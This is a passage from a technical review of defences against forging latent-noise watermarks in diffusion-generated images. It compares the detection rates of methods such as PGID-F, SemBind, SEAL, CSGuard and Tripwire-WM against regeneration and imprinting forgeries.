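The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $P^{-1}\hat P$ are the factors by which the variance has grown or shrunk along particular directions. If nothing has changed, they all equal 1 and the distance is 0. Doubling or halving the variance in only one direction gives a distance of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The final score is the average of the five largest patch distances.

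Both measures need the original noise, although Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to store generation data for every picture. Wang and colleagues rebuild the noise for their comparison instead of storing it. Their verifier reads the picture's serial number and the signs of the noise values from the mark, then rebuilds the sizes of those values from the serial number and a secret key. This works only if the operator used that key to draw the sizes when generating the picture. For older pictures, the operator would need to have kept the noise or the random seed that produced it.

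### What the authors' own tests found

Lee and colleagues report their results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forgery looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are their results for regeneration forgeries of Gaussian Shading marks:

| Operator's model | Forger's model | Cosine test | Covariance test |
|---|---|---|---|
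| SDXL | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| PixArt-Σ | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.933 | 0.993 |

The tests separate forgeries almost perfectly when the two models differ. When the models are the same, Lee and colleagues summarise their scores as above 0.955 for the cosine test and 0.928 for the covariance test, but these figures hold only for Stable Diffusion 2.1. When both models were Stable Diffusion 3, the lowest scores were 0.919 for the cosine test and 0.700 for the covariance test.

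A test with a high AUC can still be weak in practice, because AUC averages over all thresholds and an operator has to choose one that rarely flags genuine pictures. The cosine test reached an AUC of 0.977 for the PRC mark with the same model. If the scores of genuine and forged pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, that test would catch only about 60% of forgeries at a threshold that flags 0.5% of genuine pictures.

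AUC measured on undamaged pictures also doesn't account for the effects of compression and blurring. Lee and colleagues applied 14 kinds of damage to genuine pictures and found that similarity stayed high in most cases, but they didn't set a threshold or count false alarms. They rejected squared error as a detector because damaged genuine pictures overlapped with forgeries. The cosine test should have a similar weakness, since the two measures are equivalent when the spread of the noise is unchanged.

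Lee and colleagues also prove that genuine and forged pictures become separable as the number of noise values grows. The proof assumes that the angle for genuine pictures shrinks towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with an angle of 27 degrees on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They acknowledge that the two groups can overlap in practice if the forger's model is very similar to the operator's or if a genuine picture is badly damaged.

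### Cleaning the picture and looking again

PGID-F, a method by Duong and colleagues, checks for forgery without a record of the original noise. After finding a mark in a picture, the verifier cleans the picture's latent, inverts it again and checks whether the mark is still there. If the mark has vanished, the verifier treats the picture as a forgery.

Duong and colleagues designed the method to detect imprinting. They treat the forger's changes to the photograph as noise that a diffusion model can remove. A genuine watermark shaped the scene itself, so it should survive this denoising better than a forged one.

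The verifier first inverts the picture as usual and saves the latent $z_t$ at every noise level. It then cleans the latent in cycles. In cycle $i$, it inverts the latent by $i-3$ steps (or not at all in the first three cycles) and then removes noise for $i$ steps. After each inversion step, it also pushes the working latent $\hat z$ slightly away from the saved one:

$$\hat z\;\leftarrow\;\hat z+\gamma\,(\hat z-z_t),\qquad \gamma=0.001$$

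The push has little effect. The method works because it removes more noise than the inversion adds. When Duong and colleagues made the two amounts of noise equal, the verifier still found the mark in every forgery.

They used 15 cycles (78 inversion steps and 120 denoising steps) for most marks and 7 cycles for the more fragile PRC mark. The operator used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the forger used either the same model or Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the cleaning, the verifier found the mark in nearly all the imprinting forgeries. With it, the verifier found Gaussian Shading in at most 14% of them and PRC in at most 4%. It still found Gaussian Shading in all 100 genuine pictures tested, and PRC in 93%.

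After cleaning, genuine pictures with Gaussian Shading marks still matched on 89% of the bits on average, while forgeries fell to between 54% and 63%. PGID-F also reduced detection of Jain and colleagues' latent-matching forgeries of Gaussian Shading marks from 99% to 2%. Checking a picture took about 12 seconds instead of 2, which is manageable if the operator checks only suspicious pictures.

These tests checked genuine marks only on undamaged pictures, and they included no forgeries made by regeneration. Duong and colleagues say that PGID-F can't protect against attacks that add no perturbation. A regenerated picture has no added changes to remove, because the whole picture was generated from Bob's noise, as a genuine one would be.

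### All three on the same pictures

In their November 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the three tests on PRC and Gaussian Shading++ marks, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the operator's model. They set the cosine and covariance tests to pass 99.5% of undamaged genuine pictures. They ran PGID-F with only 4 cycles, the gentlest setting at which all its parts still operate, to preserve as many genuine marks as possible. The ranges cover both marks and both prompt collections:

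| Share flagged as forged | Cosine | Covariance | PGID-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration, operator's model | 19.7–33.7% | 13.7–28.6% | 18.6–45.7% |
| Regeneration, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 65.5–70.5% | 0.7–3.5% | 13.0–26.1% |
| Imprinting, operator's model | 2–8% | 0–2% | 2–23% |
| Imprinting, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 54–72% | 0% | 2–26% |
| Genuine, untouched | 0.3–2.0% | 0.1–2.3% | 1.6–6.9% |
| Genuine, JPEG | 28–47% | 0–0.3% | 4.4–15.3% |
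| Genuine, blurred | 95.6–98.0% | 0.2–3.1% | 56.5–82.9% |
| Genuine, lightly redrawn by a diffusion model | 78.1–88.3% | 0–0.1% | 0.8–3.4% |

The cosine test caught at most about a third of the regeneration forgeries made with the operator's model, but flagged nearly every blurred genuine picture. It fails for the same reason as a stricter threshold. Under the equal-spread assumption, the cosine also determines the share of wrong signs, so the test mostly measures how damaged the noise is, and blurring can damage the noise more than a careful forger does.

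The covariance test is much less likely to flag genuine pictures as forged. Its highest false-alarm rate was 7.5%, on pictures smoothed with a median filter. However, it missed most forgeries of every kind.

PGID-F did far worse against imprinting here than in its inventors' tests. The gentler setting of 4 cycles probably explains much of the difference, because it involves only 10 denoising steps and one inversion step. More cycles would probably catch more forgeries, but Duong and colleagues found that adding cycles also erases more genuine marks. Even at 4 cycles, PGID-F flagged more than half of the blurred genuine pictures, so an operator has little room to make it stricter.

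### Why the operator's own model leaves so little evidence

The cosine test detects the error that a mismatched model leaves, which Lee and colleagues' theorem treats as unavoidable. A forger with the operator's model doesn't add that error. The forgery has only the ordinary error of inverting a picture without its prompt, which genuine pictures also have, though the forgery has been inverted one more time. Blurring can hide the difference between 27 and 43 degrees, but the difference between 27 and 68 is much easier to see.

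Lee and colleagues argue that a forger with exactly the same model as the operator is less representative of real threats. That may be true for a company whose weights have never leaked, but not for an operator that runs an open model. An operator that runs a fine-tuned version of an open model may be little safer.

A different model doesn't always make forgeries easier to catch, though. When the forger switched from the operator's model to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cosine test caught two to three times as many regeneration forgeries, but the covariance test and PGID-F caught fewer. This is partly because fewer of those forgeries carried a readable mark, but both tests also flagged a smaller share of the ones that did. For PRC marks on pictures made from captions, PGID-F's share fell from 42% to 30% and the covariance test's from 14% to 2%. These two tests must therefore respond to more than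 mismatch, and an operator would have to measure how well they work on forgeries from each model that a forger might plausibly use.

### Who pays for a false alarm

An alarm means that the verifier considers the picture forged, so a false alarm favours the user whose mark the picture carries. If Bob really did generate a harmful picture and it was blurred before anyone reported it, the cosine test would almost certainly classify it as a forgery and give him a false defence. This could happen even if Bob didn't know about the test, because someone else could have blurred the picture while reposting it.

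A false alarm can also harm innocent people. If the verifier flags Bob's harmless lighthouse picture after someone blurs it, the operator may suspect the person who posted it of forging Bob's watermark. A platform that relies on the verifier may also stop labelling the picture as AI-generated, although it is.

Accepting a forgery as genuine is worse for a framed user than rejecting a genuine picture. When the forger had the operator's model, the verifier still accepted 62% to 76% of regeneration forgeries with the cosine test, 66% to 83% with the covariance test and 45% to 78% with PGID-F. If the operator took a pass as confirmation that Bob made the picture, the test would strengthen a false accusation. With the covariance test, the verifier accepted undamaged genuine pictures only 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as these forgeries, so a pass is very weak evidence against him.

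## Marks that stop working when the content changes

A verifier that looks for errors in the recovered noise has trouble telling a careful forgery from a blurred original. With content binding, the operator avoids that comparison by making the mark depend on what the picture shows. The mark from Bob's picture of a lighthouse then fails on a harmful picture, even if the forger has copied every number in Bob's noise.

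The operator has to bind the mark to the content while generating the picture, so content binding can't protect pictures that users have already posted. The mark also goes into the noise before the picture exists, so the operator can't look at the picture to decide what to write. The operator does have the prompt at that point, but the verifier won't have it later.

The usual solution is to generate a throwaway draft from the user's prompt and describe it in some compact form. The operator then writes a mark that depends on this description and generates the picture that the user receives. To check a picture, the verifier describes it in the same form. If the prompt asks for a lighthouse, the draft and the final picture show different lighthouses, so the description has to be coarse enough to come out nearly the same for both, yet fine enough to change when someone replaces the lighthouse.

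### How SemBind flips the signs

*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds content binding to Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC and Gaussian Shading++, marks that an operator may already use. Four of the team's six members also invented Gaussian Shading.

SemBind represents a picture as a 1,024-bit code. A public image-recognition network called DINOv2 first summarises the picture as 1,536 numbers. A smaller network, which the operator trains and keeps secret, turns the summary into the code. Zhang and colleagues call the two networks together the semantic masker. They trained it on about three million pictures: 16 generated from each of 96,041 prompts, and an altered copy of each picture (cropped, compressed or blurred, for example).

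The training rewards codes that agree within a prompt and disagree between prompts. During training, a code is a list of 1,024 numbers between −1 and 1. Let $s_{ij}$ be the average product of the matching numbers in the codes of pictures $i$ and $j$, which is close to 1 if the codes agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For every pair of pictures $i$ and $j$ from the same prompt, the training tries to make this quantity small:

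$$\ln\Big(\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}\Big)-\frac{s_{ij}}{\tau}$$

Here $k$ runs over all the other pictures in the training batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the training responds to small differences. The quantity falls as each code becomes more like the codes from its own prompt than like the others. Other terms push every number towards −1 or 1, so rounding it to a bit loses little information.

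This worked well on plain captions. The codes of two pictures from the same prompt differed in 73 of the 1,024 bits on average, and codes from different prompts differed in 509, about as many as two random codes would. For the elaborate prompts that users write, the averages were 103 and 429. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their training data, 88% of which came from captions.

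To mark Bob's picture, the operator repeats the draft's code 16 times to cover all 16,384 noise values and shuffles the result with a secret key. Each 1 in the shuffled code becomes a minus in a mask, and each 0 becomes a plus. The operator multiplies the marked noise by this mask, which flips the sign of the noise at every minus. The verifier computes the code of the picture it receives, rebuilds the mask, inverts the picture to estimate its noise, and multiplies that noise by the rebuilt mask. If the two masks agree, the second multiplication undoes the sign flips.

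Here is an example with eight noise values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of Bob's mark | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | − |
| Mask from the draft lighthouse | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| Signs written into the noise | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| Unmasked with the lighthouse mask | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | − |
| Mask from the harmful picture | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − |
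| Unmasked with the harmful picture's mask | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − |

The lighthouse picture's mask restores every sign. The harmful picture's mask differs at positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, so those four signs come out wrong. Guessing would also get about four of the eight signs right, so the verifier finds no mark.

If the original mark is undetectable, the masked one is too. The draft comes from separate noise, so the mask is independent of the values whose signs it flips. Bell-curve noise is still bell-curve noise after its signs are flipped at independently chosen places. Anyone who could recognise masked marks could therefore also recognise unmasked ones by adding a mask first.

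The draft slows generation. Wang and colleagues found that releasing a picture took 5.95 seconds with SemBind and 2.95 seconds without it. SemBind added very little to the time needed to check a picture.

### How much of the noise to mask

The mask ratio $\sigma$ is the share of noise values that the mask covers. Suppose that inversion has reversed a share $e$ of the signs, and that a share $h$ of the code bits differ between the draft and the picture under inspection. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of wrong signs after unmasking is

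$$q=e+\sigma h(1-2e)$$

The next table applies this to PRC, which becomes unreadable when about 36% to 39% of the signs are wrong. The 24% for forgeries follows from the errors Lee and colleagues measured when the forger had the operator's model. The values of $h$ for forgeries come from the average distances between codes, and the damaged pictures are invented examples.

| Picture | Signs wrong before unmasking | Code bits that differ | Wrong with no mask | Half mask | Full mask |
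|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, damaged | 34% | 7% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Genuine, damage also changes the code | 34% | 25% | 34% | 38% | 42% |
| Forged from a caption picture | 24% | 50% | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| Forged from a user-prompt picture | 24% | 42% | 24% | 35% | 46% |

A full mask would make the marks in nearly all forgeries unreadable, but also those in some genuine pictures that have been damaged. A half mask keeps more of the genuine marks readable, but it leaves forgeries right at PRC's decoding limit, so some will get through. Zhang and colleagues used a half mask for PRC and Gaussian Shading++.

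Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading were both given a full mask, which Gaussian Shading needs. With a half mask, a forgery made from a caption picture would have 37% of its signs wrong, but a vote among the 64 copies of each bit would still get about 98% of the bits right.

### SemBind's own results

Zhang and colleagues made 100 forgeries for each combination of mark, prompt collection and attack. The operator used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and they set every detector to misread one unmarked picture in a million. Without SemBind, the verifier accepted 84% to 100% of forgeries made with the operator's own model. With SemBind it accepted these shares:

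| Mark | Mask ratio | Regeneration, captions | Regeneration, user prompts | Imprinting, captions | Imprinting, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 1 | 14% | 54% | 8% | 2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 1 | 6% | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| PRC | 0.5 | 50% | 51% | 27% | 25% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 0.5 | 25% | 43% | 59% | 49% |

Gaussian Shading goes from 6% on captions to 60% on user prompts, which the formula may explain. With a full mask and 42% of the code bits different, about 46% of the signs are wrong, so the vote would recover roughly 191 of 256 bits, enough to pass. With half the code bits different, it would recover about 128.

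A forger using Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse against PRC and Gaussian Shading++, where the verifier accepted 3% to 15% of regeneration forgeries. The mismatch gave the full-mask marks little protection. On user prompts, the verifier still accepted 48% of those forgeries for Tree-Ring and 56% for Gaussian Shading.

The best results came from FLUX.1. Zhang and colleagues applied Gaussian Shading and the same masker to that model, without retraining, and made the forgeries with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Acceptance of regeneration forgeries fell from 47% to 1% on captions and from 78% to 0% on user prompts, and the verifier accepted no imprinting forgeries. FLUX.1 already adds a good deal of error to such forgeries, so a mismatched mask needs to add less.

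Six kinds of ordinary damage to genuine pictures reduced detection by less than one extra percentage point on average for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Detection fell by about 5 points for PRC and 3 to 4 for Gaussian Shading++.

### The November 2026 retest

Wang and colleagues tested SemBind as a baseline for their own defence, using the masker that Zhang and colleagues released. The tests covered only PRC and Gaussian Shading++, both with a half mask. When the forger had the operator's model, the verifier still accepted 16.9% to 61.4% of regeneration forgeries and up to 55.0% of imprinting forgeries.

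That sounds much worse than a defence that "substantially reduces" forgery, but the two papers are closer than their summaries suggest:

| Forgeries accepted with SemBind, operator's model | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PRC, regeneration, captions | 50% | 16.9% |
| PRC, regeneration, user prompts | 51% | 38.2% |
| Gaussian Shading++, regeneration, captions | 25% | 46.2% |
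| Gaussian Shading++, regeneration, user prompts | 43% | 61.4% |
| PRC, imprinting, captions | 27% | 17.0% |
| PRC, imprinting, user prompts | 25% | 9.0% |
| Gaussian Shading++, imprinting, captions | 59% | 55.0% |
| Gaussian Shading++, imprinting, user prompts | 49% | 43.0% |

For PRC, the retest's results are more favourable to SemBind than the original paper's. They are less favourable only for regeneration with Gaussian Shading++. Much of the apparent gap comes from what each team emphasised. The original paper's lowest acceptance rates are for full-mask marks or for forgers without the operator's model, while Wang and colleagues tested only half-mask marks and emphasise the results against the strongest forger.

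Chance can't explain the gap between 50% and 16.9%, since a rate near 50% measured on 100 forgeries is uncertain by only about 10 points either way. The two teams probably ran the underlying marks differently, because the same pattern appears without SemBind. Wang and colleagues' verifier accepted 97% of undefended Gaussian Shading++ forgeries from caption pictures, while Zhang and colleagues' accepted 84%. For genuine Gaussian Shading++ pictures with added visual noise, the rates were 100% and 87%. With PRC, Wang and colleagues' verifier had the lower rates, accepting 75% of undefended forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 against 93%, and 91% of blurred originals against 96%. A more error-tolerant version of a mark should also survive a mismatched mask more often, which fits the direction of the gaps. The teams also inverted pictures differently, and neither tested which of these choices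 mattered.

The retest also found that SemBind caused more genuine pictures to be rejected after blurring than in Zhang and colleagues' main test. For PRC on user prompts, it cut the acceptance of blurred originals from 84.1% to 60.2%, a loss of 23.9 points. The loss from the same blur was 14 points in the main test, but 23 on a larger collection of user prompts in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. They attribute such losses to the masker's limited training on filtered pictures. The training pictures had blurs with a radius of at most 1.5, and none had gone through a median filter, while both teams tested a blur radius of 3.

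### Getting the right code on the wrong picture

A forger could beat content binding by giving the harmful picture the same code as Bob's picture. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

One attack is to train a copy of the masker. In a test of this attack, the forger had the original training data, design and settings, and only the random seed was different. Five maskers trained this way disagreed with one another on about half the bits, as unrelated codes would. Training fixes only the distances between codes, so many different sets of bits satisfy it equally well.

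The second test pasted a harmless picture of a cat over the target picture. The combined picture's code stayed far from the cat's code until the cat was about 90% as wide and tall as the target. At that size, the cat covered most of what a forger would want to show.

Neither test covers a forger who attacks DINOv2. The secret part of the masker takes only DINOv2's summary as input, so any picture with the same summary as Bob's gets Bob's code. An operator therefore has reason to use a private image-recognition network, or at least to keep secret which network it uses.

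A forger may not need to attack the code if the harmful picture resembles Bob's, because the masker learns to treat all pictures from one prompt alike. Wang and colleagues trained a similar network and warn that it can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another. If Bob has generated a man speaking at a podium, content binding may not stop a forger from putting a different man there. Small edits to Bob's own picture can also change its meaning while leaving most of the scene intact, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test these.

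### SEAL did it earlier

SEAL, which appeared in March 2025, tied the initial noise to the picture's content and tested the result against regeneration. The *SemBind* preprint followed ten months later and doesn't cite SEAL. SemBind was published at ICML in 2026, and its conference page wrongly calls it "the first defense framework for latent-based watermarks against black-box forgery". SemBind has a narrower claim to being first, because it works on top of existing marks and preserves their undetectability, whereas SEAL is a mark of its own.

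Arabi and colleagues also start with a draft. One program writes a caption for it and another turns the caption into a list of numbers $\mathbf v$, so that captions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The operator divides the noise into 1,024 patches of 16 values. For each patch it uses a secret key to draw seven random directions $\mathbf r_1,\dots,\mathbf r_7$ and records the signs of

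$$\langle\mathbf v,\mathbf r_1\rangle,\;\dots,\;\langle\mathbf v,\mathbf r_7\rangle$$

These seven signs, the patch's position and the key determine the random seed for the patch's noise. The verifier captions the picture, rebuilds the noise that this caption would have produced and counts the patches that match the noise recovered by inverting the picture.

If the two captions are at an angle $\theta$, a random direction gives both the same sign with probability $1-\theta/180^\circ$. A patch needs seven agreements:

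$$\rho(\theta)=\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{7}$$

This predicts about 137 matching patches out of 1,024 at 45 degrees, and still 8 at 90 degrees, where the captions have nothing in common. Arabi and colleagues calculate that, with the boundary at 55 degrees, the verifier accepts 99.8% of pictures at 50 degrees and fewer than one in a thousand at 65.

That calculation assumes the verifier recognises every patch that should match. When the forger had the operator's own model, SEAL's AUC for regeneration forgeries was 0.708. Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring scored 0.000, so SEAL was clearly better but still far from reliable.

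Wang and colleagues retested SEAL on captions, again with the operator's model, and found that the number of patches required makes a large difference:

| Matching patches required | Genuine, untouched | Genuine, after damage | Regeneration forgeries | Imprinting forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original setting) | 97.5% | 72.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 85.6% | 44.4% | 32.0% |

The lower setting gives the same false-positive rate as the other marks, one in a million, but that rate applies only to unmarked pictures. A forger who copies all of Bob's noise can expect about 8 patches to match by luck even under an unrelated caption, so a threshold of 5 would accept many such forgeries. At the original setting, SEAL rejected more forgeries than SemBind did with PRC, but SemBind accepted about 90% of genuine pictures after the same five kinds of damage.

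SEAL is convenient to run because it needs no record of past noise. However, two pictures with similar captions and the same key share many patches of noise, so SEAL's mark, unlike PRC's, isn't undetectable across pictures.

### CSGuard uses a secret path instead

*CSGuard*, from May 2026, also claims to be the first forgery-resistant scheme of its kind. It aims to make Bob's noise impossible to recover properly without a secret, whatever the picture shows, and it doesn't use content binding.

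The secret is a large random matrix $A$. Multiplying a latent by $A$ gives a list of measurements, 0.8 times as many as the latent has numbers. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a technique for rebuilding a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. Partway through generation, the operator takes the model's current guess at the clean latent, $\hat z_0$, and stores its measurements as $y=A\hat z_0$. At every later step it replaces the new guess with

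$$\hat z_0'=\hat z_0-A^{\dagger}(A\hat z_0-y)$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, which turns a difference in measurements back into the smallest change to the latent that would produce it. The new guess therefore has exactly the measurements $y$, and the rest of it can still develop. The verifier takes $y$ from the finished picture and applies the same correction while inverting. A forger without $A$ can't apply it, so the forger's inversion should drift away from Bob's noise.

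The correction adds less than 1% to the generation time and needs no draft. Tracing could take a lot of computation, though, because *CSGuard* gives each user a separate matrix. The verifier has to choose a matrix before inverting the picture, so finding an unknown user among a million could take a million inversions. Sharing one matrix among all users would avoid this, but a single leak would then affect everyone.

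The tests used Gaussian Shading marks, a false-positive rate of one in ten billion, and a forger with Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Operator's model | Regeneration forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 6.25% |
| SDXL | 28.12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 93.75% |

The verifier accepted every undamaged genuine picture on all four models. On SDXL, ordinary Gaussian Shading accepted 100% of forgeries, so the verifier's 28.12% is a large improvement. These percentages are all multiples of one thirty-second, which suggests that each test used only 32 pictures. If so, the true rate for SDXL could plausibly be from about 16% to 45%.

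The last row is more damaging, because a forger who has the operator's model but not the matrix still succeeds 94% of the time. This suggests that the secret matrix alone does not stop forgeries. The constraint apparently adds some error to every forgery, but only enough to spoil the mark when a mismatched model has already added more. Starting the correction earlier in generation blocks more forgeries, but at the extreme setting the verifier also fails to recognise genuine pictures. *CSGuard* acknowledges the weakness against identical models and offers a separate check on the recovered noise, which classified 79.68% of pictures correctly in that case. The matrix therefore offers little protection to an operator whose model is public or closely related to a public one.

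## Marks that report an attempted forgery

When SemBind stops a forgery, the mark becomes unreadable and the verifier reports the picture as unmarked, as it would an ordinary photograph. The operator never learns that someone tried to frame Bob, so it can't warn him, look for the forger, replace its key or alert the platforms that received the picture. Bob doesn't find out either, and the forger can try again with another of his pictures.

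Wang and colleagues argue that a watermark should report forgeries as well as reject them, much as security engineers log the attacks they block. Their design from November 2026, Tripwire-WM, leaves Bob's mark readable in a forged picture, along with a hidden summary of what his own picture showed. If the verifier finds Bob's mark and the summary of a lighthouse in a picture of something else, that is positive evidence that somebody reused his noise.

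### Using the sizes as well as the signs

PRC and Gaussian Shading++ write the mark only in the signs of the noise values. In both, the sizes are random and carry no information, so Tripwire-WM uses them to hold a 128-bit summary of the picture's content. The signs still carry the mark, along with a 32-bit generation number. The number is a counter that the operator never repeats under the same key, so one key is enough for about 4.3 billion pictures.

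To make a picture, the operator goes through these steps:

1. It takes the next generation number and encodes it in a pattern of signs, using PRC or Gaussian Shading++.
2. From the number and a secret key, it computes 16,384 reference sizes, which follow the bell curve with the signs removed, and 16,384 random bits called a one-time pad.
3. It combines the signs with the reference sizes and generates a draft picture from the user's prompt.
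4. A secret hashing network turns the draft into the 128-bit summary.
5. An error-correcting code spreads the summary over 16,384 bits, and the operator flips each bit where the pad has a 1.
6. Each of these bits decides whether one reference size stays the same or changes. The operator generates the final picture from the resulting sizes and the original signs.

As in SemBind, the draft stands in for the final picture, and the hashing network learns to give nearly identical summaries to pictures made from the same prompt. Here the draft and the final picture also share all their signs and about half their sizes.

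### Swapping small sizes for large ones

To write a 1, the operator replaces a reference size with its mirror image in the ranking of sizes. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the share of the standard bell curve below $a$. The share of sizes below $a$, and the swap, are then

$$F(a)=2\Phi(a)-1,\qquad \mathrm{Flip}(a)=F^{-1}\bigl(1-F(a)\bigr)$$

Suppose a reference size is 0.30. About 24% of sizes are smaller, so its mirror image is 1.19, the value that about 24% of sizes exceed. The operator keeps 0.30 to write a 0 and uses 1.19 to write a 1. The verifier can recompute the 0.30 from the generation number and the key, so it can tell which size the operator used. Anyone else sees only a number that could have come from ordinary noise.

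The swap leaves the distribution of sizes unchanged. For a random size $a$, $F(a)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Flip}(a)\le x\bigr)=P\bigl(F(a)\ge 1-F(x)\bigr)=F(x)$$

which is the distribution that $a$ had to begin with.

This works only if the bits are independent of the sizes. If the operator wrote a 1 wherever the reference size was small, every small size would become large and the noise would look wrong. The bits could depend on the sizes because the summary describes the draft, and the draft depends on the reference sizes. The pad removes this dependence because flipping the summary's bits according to an independent random pattern gives random bits, whatever the summary was.

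Wang and colleagues prove that Tripwire-WM is undetectable if the mark in the signs is undetectable and the secret generator of pads and sizes is sound. The known weaknesses in PRC's code therefore carry over to Tripwire-WM. An operator could avoid them by switching to a stronger code for the signs, without changing how it writes the summary.

### Reading the summary

The sizes are harder to recover than the signs. Inversion shrinks them and adds errors, and the swap barely changes sizes near the middle of the range. The mirror image of 0.65, for example, is 0.70.

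The error-correcting code makes up for this with redundancy. It adds a 24-bit checksum to the summary and spreads the resulting 152 bits over all 16,384 values, or about 108 values per bit. If the checksum fails, the decoder returns nothing. Wang and colleagues calculate that the decoder returns a wrong summary less than once in two million attempts, and in their tests all 23,308 summaries it returned were correct.

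In theory, the summary stays readable until about 44% of the signs are wrong, while both marks stop working at 36% to 39%. A verifier that can read the mark should therefore nearly always be able to read the summary. Among genuine pictures with a readable mark, many of them damaged, the summary was unreadable in less than 0.5% with Gaussian Shading++ and in 2% to 3% with PRC. PRC does worse because its decoder sometimes reads the generation number correctly but gets many of the signs wrong, and the verifier needs the signs to interpret the sizes.

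The verifier runs the hashing network on the picture it received and compares the result with the summary in the noise. Some bits of the summary are more stable than others, so they don't all count equally. If bit $j$ differs in a share $p_j$ of the pairs of draft and final picture, the score is

$$S=\sum_{j\ \text{agrees}}\ln\bigl(2(1-p_j)\bigr)+\sum_{j\ \text{differs}}\ln(2p_j)$$

For a stable bit with $p_j=5\%$, agreement adds 0.64 to the score and disagreement subtracts 2.30. For an unstable bit with $p_j=30\%$, the amounts are 0.34 and 0.51. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of undamaged genuine pictures pass. At that threshold, 1.4% of pictures also pass when compared with the summary of an unrelated prompt, because many everyday scenes have similar summaries.

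The verifier gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the verifier found | Accepts the picture | Alerts the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked | No readable mark | No | No |
| Watermarked | A mark and a summary that fits the picture | Yes | No |
| Forged | A mark and a summary of something else | No | Yes |
| Unverified | A mark but no readable summary | No | No |

The result "unverified" is meant for genuine pictures that have been heavily processed. The verifier can't confirm their content, but it detects no sign of forgery.

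### From an alert to the picture that was abused

A forged picture keeps the generation number of its source, so the operator can tell Bob which of his pictures someone used. Several alerts with the same number would show that someone used that source repeatedly.

The verifier can reach its verdict without a record of past pictures, but the operator needs a log to connect the number with an account. Even if the signs also hold an account number, Wang and colleagues advise naming a user as the source only when the verdict is Watermarked.

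An alert shows that the noise came from one picture and the content from somewhere else. It doesn't identify the forger, because anyone with a copy of Bob's picture, including Bob, could have combined the two.

Qiu and colleagues rebuild the abused picture from the prompt and random seed stored in their mark, so the operator needs no archive. A language model compresses the prompt to an average of 73 bits for short captions and 380 bits for user-written prompts. A limit of 1,500 bits is enough for all but 0.17% of the user-written prompts.

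The new copy is exact only if the operator runs the same model with the same settings and gets the same numerical results, so the operator would have to keep old versions of its system. The seed is only 8 bits long, which limits each user to 256 different pictures per prompt. Qiu and colleagues leave the comparison of the two pictures to a person or a program of the operator's choice. The recovered lighthouse is strong evidence for an investigator, but the system does not flag forgeries itself, so it has no detection error rate to measure.

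### How well the alerts work

Wang and colleagues tested Tripwire-WM with 1,000 regeneration forgeries and 100 imprinting forgeries for each combination of mark and prompt collection. These are the results when the forger had the operator's own model, Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Mark and source pictures | Genuine, accepted | Regeneration, accepted | Regeneration, flagged | Imprinting, accepted | Imprinting, flagged |
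|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRC, captions | 99.6% | 1.4% | 94.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++, captions | 99.0% | 1.8% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| PRC, user prompts | 99.6% | 13.4% | 78.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++, user prompts | 99.2% | 11.3% | 81.9% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier missed very few forgeries that it had a chance to report. With PRC on captions, it neither accepted nor flagged 4.3% of the regeneration forgeries. Without any defence, 4.4% of such forgeries had no readable mark, so nearly all of the 4.3% had probably failed anyway.

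When the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead, the verifier accepted about as many regeneration forgeries but flagged only 62% to 81% of them, because more had lost the mark. The number of alerts is therefore a minimum for the number of attempts.

The result for imprinting is good, but even with no acceptances in 100 attempts, the true acceptance rate for any one row could be as high as 3%.

As with SemBind, the weaker results on user prompts probably come from training mostly on captions. The risk is also higher when the two scenes are similar. On user prompts, the verifier accepted 4% of forgeries when the harmful prompt was among the 10% least similar to the original, and 24% to 27% when it was among the 10% most similar. The averages in the table therefore understate the danger to Bob if the harmful picture shows roughly what he asked for.

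Tripwire-WM improves on SemBind partly because it separates two kinds of error. In SemBind, a change of content adds wrong signs to those that inversion causes, and the verifier checks only whether the total is too high. Tripwire-WM first recovers the summary exactly and then checks whether it fits the image. When Wang and colleagues put the first 128 bits of SemBind's own network into Tripwire-WM, the verifier accepted 6.4% of regeneration forgeries with PRC and 7.5% with Gaussian Shading++ on captions, compared with 16.9% and 46.2% for SemBind itself.

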